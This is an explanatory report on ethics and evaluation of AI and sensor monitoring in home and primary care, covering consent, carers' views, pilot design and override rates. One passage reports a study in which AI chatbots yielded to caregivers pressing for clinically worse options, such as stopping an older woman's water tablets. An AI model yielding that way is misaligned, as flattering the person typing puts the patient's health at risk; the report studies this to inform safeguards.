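A useful rule is to make monitoring easier to reduce than to extend. If a patient objects to a sensor while confused, the service pauses it and asks again later, but it does not install a new camera if the patient agrees to one while confused. Pausing a sensor can still be dangerous, for example when the patient has just come home from hospital, so the plan should state which sensors need to be replaced by a phone call or a visit while they are paused.

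If a patient can't decide about home monitoring even when she is most able to, someone else must decide in her best interests. That person must consider whether something less restrictive would serve the same purpose, and what her past and present wishes are. For example, she might have always hated being watched, or she might have been quick to install a burglar alarm.

### When the daughter speaks for her mother

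Her daughter can often provide this kind of history, such as "Mum never liked strangers in her bedroom". But when the daughter says "I couldn't live with myself if she fell", she is expressing her own wishes rather than her mother's, and the nurse should respond with support, not with another sensor. In England and Wales, being next of kin gives the daughter no authority to decide for her mother. If her mother has given her a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, she can use it only when her mother lacks capacity to make the decision in question.

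A practical test is to ask a patient's daughter, "What would your mother say?" and then ask the mother alone. Kim and colleagues interviewed participants individually so they would speak more freely. They excluded relatives to focus on professional care, so we can't tell from their study how often patients and families disagree.

AI can make this problem worse because the daughter is often the one who types the questions. Suppose she tells a chatbot that she would like to stop her mother's water tablets because her mother keeps getting up at night to use the toilet and might fall. Her worry is reasonable, but without the tablets, fluid could build up in her mother's body.

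Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how AI models respond to pressure from caregivers. They wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidance, a third each about older people, children and animals. A simulated caregiver either asked neutral questions or pressed for a clinically worse option, over up to five exchanges. Another AI model judged whether the advice remained appropriate.

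The models' first answers were mostly appropriate. When the caregiver first asked a neutral question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave appropriate advice in 96.4% of cases. By the fifth exchange, its advice in those cases had become inappropriate in 3.9% of neutral conversations and 33.9% of those in which the caregiver wanted the worse option. The latter figure rose to 65.2% when the caregiver also gave practical reasons, such as that the right care was hard to manage. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed to inappropriate advice in 19.3% of neutral conversations and 70.2% of those in which the caregiver wanted the worse option. Much of its decline came after a single follow-up message.

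In 112 of the cases about older people, Mishra and colleagues compared requests for the worse option from the patient with the same requests from an adult child. It made almost no difference who asked. The request raised the rate of bad advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child. The models also rarely tried to find out what the patient wanted. When a caregiver pressed for the worse option, the models asked about the patient's preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where they first gave bad advice, and in 17.5% of final replies in conversations where the advice stayed sound.

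The size of the effect is uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of conversations and also found more bad advice when the caregiver pressed for it, but by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 for the AI judge on the same conversations. The simulated caregivers also kept repeating their request, which real relatives may not do.

Mishra and colleagues tested one safeguard, an instruction to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes, but only on the cases about children. When caregivers pressed for the worse option, GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad advice in 32.4% of cases with the instruction, compared with 40.1% without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 42.1% with the instruction and 56.7% without. This improvement is useful but far too small to rely on.

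Making the models more resistant to users' requests would also have a drawback. Patients sometimes have good reasons for wanting a choice that the study counts as worse by clinical standards. The person in Seoul, for example, preferred the floor and the dog to a bed, and the home ventilation patients in DESIREE claimed the same freedom to choose. A model that resisted every such request would protect the mother from her daughter's fears, but it would also oppose the mother's choices about her own life. It has to establish who is asking and what the patient wants before it can treat the daughter's requests differently from the mother's.

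A home care service could build three safeguards into its software, though nobody has tested them together. Before answering a relative, the software would ask what the patient has said about the matter and whether anyone has asked her. Since the advice usually got worse during the follow-up, the service could also keep the first answer and send the conversation to a nurse if a later answer contradicts it. The software would never approve stopping a medicine.

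### Carers under observation

The woman's paid carer didn't choose the sensors she works among and may not understand them. In autumn 2024, Green and colleagues held workshops with 18 home carers and six nursing assistants, nearly all of whom had worked in private homes. Over two sessions of about three hours, the participants discussed an imaginary system of home sensors with a voice assistant and an app for carers, and made models of how they would change it.

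Several home carers wanted cameras for their own protection. Clients had insulted, pinched or hit some of them, and families hadn't always believed it. But these carers also feared that a family or agency would judge them from a few seconds of footage without knowing what had happened before. One described relatives who texted her while she was working about how she was handling their mother. Another thought that carers would become "slaves to the camera".

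They proposed a sign that shows when the family is watching, a mute button, cameras that switch off in rooms where a carer is working, and a button for recording what the carer did, to give viewers some context. One of them designed separate cameras for the carer and the client, each with its own privacy settings.

The carers were less protective of their clients' privacy. Their models included a body camera, an ankle monitor and a leash for the older person, and one carer was pleased that the technology would catch a client who secretly ate chocolate. These ideas are understandable, because carers would have to deal with the fall or the high blood sugar. But they also show why a service can't ask carers and patients to speak for each other.

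The home carers worried more about job security than the nursing assistants did. One asked, "Does [this system] take away my job?" Others expected fewer hours. They also expected to be blamed when equipment went wrong. One had pressed a button on a heated toilet she didn't know how to operate, and the water burned her client. A nursing assistant can usually turn to a supervisor or an established procedure, but a home carer often works alone. Green and colleagues therefore recommend that the system make clear what a carer's role includes and when she should pass a concern on. Receiving an alert shouldn't make her responsible for working out what it means medically.

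All the home carers in the workshops were Pacific Islanders, and nobody had used the system, so carers elsewhere may have other priorities. But concern about surveillance is common in the field. LeadingAge, an American association of care providers, summarises three reports by the National Council on Aging. The reports list surveillance among the risks of AI in home care and recommend designing tools with workers and clients.

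The service could agree some rules with the 81-year-old woman's carer before the carer's first shift. It would tell the carer what each sensor records and who can see the data. It would not use the bed sensor to check whether she arrived on time. If someone complained about the carer, she would see the data and have a chance to explain them before anyone decided what to do.

### The fall sensor in the bathroom

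Suppose the daughter persuades the service to put a fall sensor on the bathroom wall. It has no camera, and her mother agrees to try it. In the second week, her mother starts switching it off in the evening. When the nurse asks about it the next morning, she says she doesn't want anything watching her wash. When the carer asks that evening, she doesn't know what the sensor is.

There are serious reasons to keep the sensor on. The woman lives alone, and if she falls and can't get up, she may lie on a cold floor until morning, which can be fatal. In the evening, she may not understand what she is giving up by switching the sensor off.

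However, the sensor can only shorten the time she spends on the floor after a fall, not prevent the fall. Suppose she falls twice a year and can't get up after one fall in four. She would then need rescuing about once every two years. If a third of her falls happen while the sensor is off, she would be stuck on the floor without its help about once every six years. These figures are invented, and they would be very different if she had already spent two nights on the floor this month.

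The evening sensor also reduces her privacy every day. Kim and colleagues heard of a patient who became distressed at having to call a care worker for every trip to the toilet, and the care worker worried about the patient's dignity. Washing unobserved may be one of the few things the 81-year-old woman still does entirely as she chooses.

The nurse should start by finding out what bothers the patient about the sensor. If it is a blinking light, a piece of tape may solve the problem. If the sensor called her daughter twice when the patient was only bending down for a towel, someone needs to adjust it. But if she objects to being watched, explaining again that the sensor has no camera will probably not help.

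The bed sensor is a less intrusive alternative. It can already detect when the woman gets up, so it could alert someone if she hasn't returned within 40 minutes at night. It would take longer to detect a fall than the bathroom sensor, and it wouldn't help before she goes to bed, so the carer could phone her at nine. The nurse needs the woman's agreement to use the bed sensor this way, because the woman accepted it only to detect fluid.

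If the woman understands on good mornings that she might lie on the floor for hours, and still doesn't want the bathroom sensor, the service should take it down. Her daughter and the nurse may think this unwise, but an unwise decision isn't evidence that she lacks capacity. If she can't weigh the risk even on her best mornings, the people deciding for her should still give a lot of weight to an objection that she repeats and explains. Locking the switch should be a last resort, used only when the risk is high and less restrictive measures haven't reduced it, and it should have an end date.

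The bed sensor and the phone call seem the better choice for this woman. They leave a real risk, which the nurse has to explain plainly to the daughter. The service should also record who made the decision and why, so that nobody blames the carer if she arrives and finds the woman on the bathroom floor.

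## Testing whether the safeguards work

A service that gives an 81-year-old woman a bed sensor and a phone call at nine has to check that someone makes the call. Accuracy tests can't show this, because they measure how often the software is right, not what people do with its output. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, reviewed 37 studies and found no robust evidence that AI support improved clinicians' diagnoses. Newer systems have done better in some trials.

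### Setting up the pilot

In a pilot of the safeguards, all the clinicians use the same AI tool, but only some use the safeguards. For example, ten GP practices might all have the mole tool, while five of them, chosen at random, also send patients the fact label and have GPs write down their own impression first. If the other five had no AI, the pilot could not separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the tool.

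Randomising practices is better than randomising patients, because a GP who gets used to recording her impression would probably do it for the comparison patients too. If every practice wants the safeguards, they can start on different, randomly assigned dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. With only ten practices, one unusually careful team could still distort the result.

The team should choose its outcomes, including one main outcome, before the first patient arrives. If it measures 20 things that the safeguards don't affect, on average one of them will appear to change significantly by chance. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) published in advance their questions for an evaluation of AI that helps to read chest scans in the English NHS. They planned to study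 accuracy, waiting times, how hospitals tell patients about the AI, and how it affects different groups. They also planned to interview up to 18 patients and carers, which can reveal why information doesn't reach people but not how often this happens.

A small pilot can detect large changes in common outcomes. Suppose a quarter of patients in the comparison practices know that AI assessed their mole, and the safeguards raise this to three quarters. About 20 patients in each group would usually be enough to show the difference. Detecting a fall in serious harm from 1% of patients to 0.5% would take about 4,700 patients in each group. Both figures assume that the team randomises individual patients. Randomising whole practices would require more patients.

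The team also needs a rule for stopping, written before it has any results to defend. For the home monitoring tool, the service could pause the pilot if three of the first 20 urgent alerts wait longer than the agreed two hours. If staff are really late for 5% of alerts, this rule would stop the pilot unnecessarily about 8% of the time. If they are late for 25%, it would stop the pilot about 91% of the time. (The calculation treats each late response as independent, but one bad weekend could produce all three.)

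If the AI or a safeguard may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the pilot should pause until a clinician from outside the team has reviewed the case. Safeguards can cause harm too. For example, a second reader who takes three weeks to look at a mole may delay treatment of a melanoma. The plan should specify who can stop the pilot and how patients will get care afterwards, for instance through daily phone calls.

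### What researchers should report about users

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report when they first try an AI tool on a small scale in real care. The guideline, called DECIDE-AI, came from a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries, and 17 of its 27 items are specific to AI. Related guidelines cover later stages. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, SPIRIT-AI covers the plan for a trial of an AI tool, and CONSORT-AI covers the report of its results.

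Many of the DECIDE-AI items concern the users, who can be clinicians or patients. The table applies the main ones to the mole tool.

| DECIDE-AI items | What the mole pilot would report |
|---|---|
| Intended users, recruitment and characteristics (2b, 3b, 9b) | Whether the GPs volunteered, and how experienced they are with skin cancer |
| Training (3c) | What they learned about the tool before the pilot |
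| Presentation and timing of the output (4c, 5b) | Whether they saw "probably benign" before or after examining the mole, and who made the final decision |
| Actual use (10a) | How often they used the tool, and whether they used it as planned |
| Agreement with the AI (12) | When and why they departed from its advice, and when it changed their minds |
| Errors (13a) | Mistakes by the software, the equipment or the GPs, with causes and possible effects on patients |
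| Usability and learning (7, 14a, 14b) | How the team studied the GPs' work with the tool, and whether they got better at using it |

After some debate, the experts decided that users count as participants in the study, because the researchers collect data about them and because their experience can change how well the tool works. A pilot with two enthusiastic GPs is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with their colleagues.

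Vasey and colleagues made a comparison group optional because early studies are usually too small to prove that a tool works, and because researchers can often estimate the results of ordinary care from existing data. This argument is weaker for safeguards. Before introducing them, few services recorded how many patients understood the AI's role or how many of its errors clinicians caught.

DECIDE-AI also omits users' trust in the AI, which the experts considered important, because there is no accepted way to measure it. A pilot can observe behaviour instead. If GPs reject fewer and fewer of the tool's wrong outputs over six months, they probably trust it too much, even if they say otherwise in a questionnaire.

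No item in DECIDE-AI covers whether patients knew about the AI, understood its role or could refuse it. A pilot meant to protect patient agency has to add these outcomes. DECIDE-AI is also a standard for reporting studies, not designing them, so a team that never examined how users learn can satisfy the relevant item by reporting that it didn't and giving a reason.

Early studies have often left out information about users. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) checked 19 studies of AI for this eye disease against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average, the studies covered 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI. None described how users were trained, how much they used the tool or how the researchers defined a significant error. About half of the studies were published before DECIDE-AI, so they could not have followed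 it. The reviewers also took patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation, so some of the 19 may have had no clinical users to describe.

### A measure for each aim

| Aim | What to measure | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patients understand | How many can say, a few days later, what the AI did and that they could refuse it | Asking "Did you understand?" |
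| Patients take part in the decision | Scores on a validated shared decision-making scale | Relying only on polite patients |
| Clinicians catch the AI's errors | Wrong outputs rejected, and right outputs rejected | Counting all overrides together |
| Alerts reach someone who can help | Time until a person with the authority and skill to act does so | Time until somebody opens the message |
| The service honours refusals | How often the software log confirms that staff didn't use the AI, and how long those patients waited | Counting completed refusal forms |
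| No group suffers more harm | Missed disease, false alarms and injuries in each group | An average for all patients |

Several shared decision-making scales are short enough for a busy clinic. CollaboRATE, which the knee decision aid trials used, has three questions. The SDM-Q-9 has nine questions about the steps of the decision, such as whether the doctor explained the options. With Observer OPTION-5, a trained rater scores a recording of the consultation. Patients often give a friendly doctor top marks, so it makes sense to combine a patient scale with an observer's scores for a sample of visits. None of the three covers AI, so the pilot needs its own questions about it.

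An average response time can hide long delays. Suppose a nurse responds to nine alerts after 20 minutes each and to the tenth after 14 hours. Her average is 102 minutes, so the service could report that it met its two-hour target. It should also report the longest delays and how many alerts missed the target.

### What an override rate can and can't show

An override rate is easy to collect, and combined with the AI's error rate, it gives the maximum number of errors clinicians could have caught. Suppose the mole tool is wrong in 5% of cases and GPs override it in 1%. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 50 errors and GPs override it ten times. Even if every override is correct, they catch only ten of the errors and the other 40 go through.

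The real result is probably worse, because some overrides will be mistakes. The team can find out by sorting the cases like this:

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The GP accepted its output | 946 | 44 |
| The GP overrode it | 4 | 6 |

These GPs caught six of the 50 errors, or 12%, and rejected four correct outputs. If their rejection rate rose to 10% of all outputs, they might be catching all 50 errors or none of them, so a higher rejection rate alone doesn't prove that oversight has improved. A GP can also reject a wrong output and replace it with another wrong answer, so reviewers should check the GP's final decision too.

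To fill in the top row of the table, the team must review cases in which the GP accepted the AI's output. If the team examines only the overrides, it will never find the 44 errors she accepted. A random sample of 100 accepted outputs would contain about four of these errors.

In real care, clinicians can miss many of an AI's dangerous mistakes. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a deployment in African primary care in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical notes. The service's overall override rate could not have revealed this, because it doesn't show which recommendations were harmful.

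### No harm in 100 patients

A team that sees no serious harm in its first 100 patients may conclude that the arrangement is safe. But if the true rate of harm were 3%, each patient would have a 97% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all 100 did would be

0.97^100 ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. The result is therefore just compatible with a rate of about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. A quick way to get this upper limit is to divide three by the number of patients. With 300 patients and no harm, it falls to about 1%, and getting it down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients.

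The limit is much higher for small groups. If only ten of the 100 patients have dark skin and none of them came to harm, the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 26%. (This figure comes from the full calculation, because the shortcut is too rough below about 30 patients.) A pilot can deal with this by recruiting more patients from groups for whom the tool may do worse, or by first testing the tool on stored photographs of their moles. The pilot also has to look for harm actively, because a melanoma that both the tool and the GP missed won't appear in the results if nobody contacts the patient again.

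### Records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision

To decide whether an override was right, reviewers need to know what information the clinician and the software had at the time. Bao and colleagues point out that a language model's written explanation may omit the findings that led to its decision. Their emergency medicine tool stores the question, the information it had about the patient, the probability of each option, and the rule that turned those probabilities into an action.

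One patient had recently had their gallbladder removed, yet from the history alone the tool put the probability of an inflamed gallbladder at 89% and of a blood clot in the lung at 5%. The probability of a clot had risen to 45% before the tool received a chest scan, which raised it to 96%. A reviewer can see both the initial error and the result that corrected it.

The tool takes about two seconds per case, so reviewers can also remove a result from a case and run it again. When Bao and colleagues removed the imaging report behind each of the tool's four confident errors, the tool reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four cases.

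This kind of log covers only the software. For the man with the mole, a complete record would also show when the GP saved her own impression, when she opened the AI's result, what she told him, what he preferred, and why they chose the plan. The biopsy result or a later check would show whether the decision turned out well.

An AI system can reach the correct diagnosis after making dangerous decisions along the way. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases in stages, giving AI systems only the information available at each point, and clinicians rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm. Among the runs on Chinese hospital records that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The figure was 76% for records from a US hospital and 40% for teaching cases. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.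 Whether the tool recognised heart failure is therefore a poor outcome measure for a home pilot, because a diagnosis made two days late would count as a success.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after a correction. The AI fixed its first error by the next stage in 25% of cases when they only told it to reconsider, and in 74% when they explained the problem and the right action. But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem followed in 30% of the cases with an explanation, compared with 20% of those without. If a tool keeps advising after an override, the pilot should therefore also check its next few recommendations.

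These tests used past records and written cases. No clinician used either system to treat a patient, so nobody knows whether such records would help a busy nurse or prevent any harm. Harm is also difficult to judge. In the work by Chen and colleagues, ten raters assessed the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly more than by chance on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. An AI judge rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% that way. A service should have several people rate harm rather than leave it to software.

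### Safeguards that exist only on paper

Staff can complete every form in a pilot without protecting anyone. The signs below are practical suggestions, which no study cited here has tested.

A buying team might fill in the Coalition for Health AI's checklist after it has signed the contract, or a nurse might tick off the checklists for 12 home installations in one sitting. To detect this, the service can compare the time each checklist was completed with the time of the decision, and look for batches that took only seconds. It should also be suspicious if no answer has ever delayed a purchase or changed where a sensor went.

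Patients can sign a consent form without understanding what they are agreeing to. If all 100 patients signed but only 30 can say a few days later that AI assessed their mole, most of them probably didn't understand. Some will have forgotten what they understood at the time, so the service should also ask a few patients before they leave the building. It should also check whether patients are being offered a choice if hundreds consent and none refuse. The tool may just be popular, but staff may not have mentioned the alternative.

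Targets for override rates can stop clinicians from overriding the AI even when no one forbids it. Suppose a manager asks for an explanation from every GP who overrides the tool in more than 2% of cases. If overrides then fall while the tool's error rate stays the same, and many GPs end up just below 2%, the target is probably changing their decisions. Their notes may record doubts they no longer act on, such as "uneven edge, AI benign, no referral". A minimum target would be no better, because GPs who need more overrides to prove their independence can reject harmless results. In that case, the number of correct outputs they override would rise.

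In home care, a nurse under pressure to respond within two hours can close an alert without acting on it. To detect this, the service can compare the alert log with its phone and visit records. If a nurse closed 12 alerts in one minute and phoned nobody, the service should first find out how many patients she was looking after that day.
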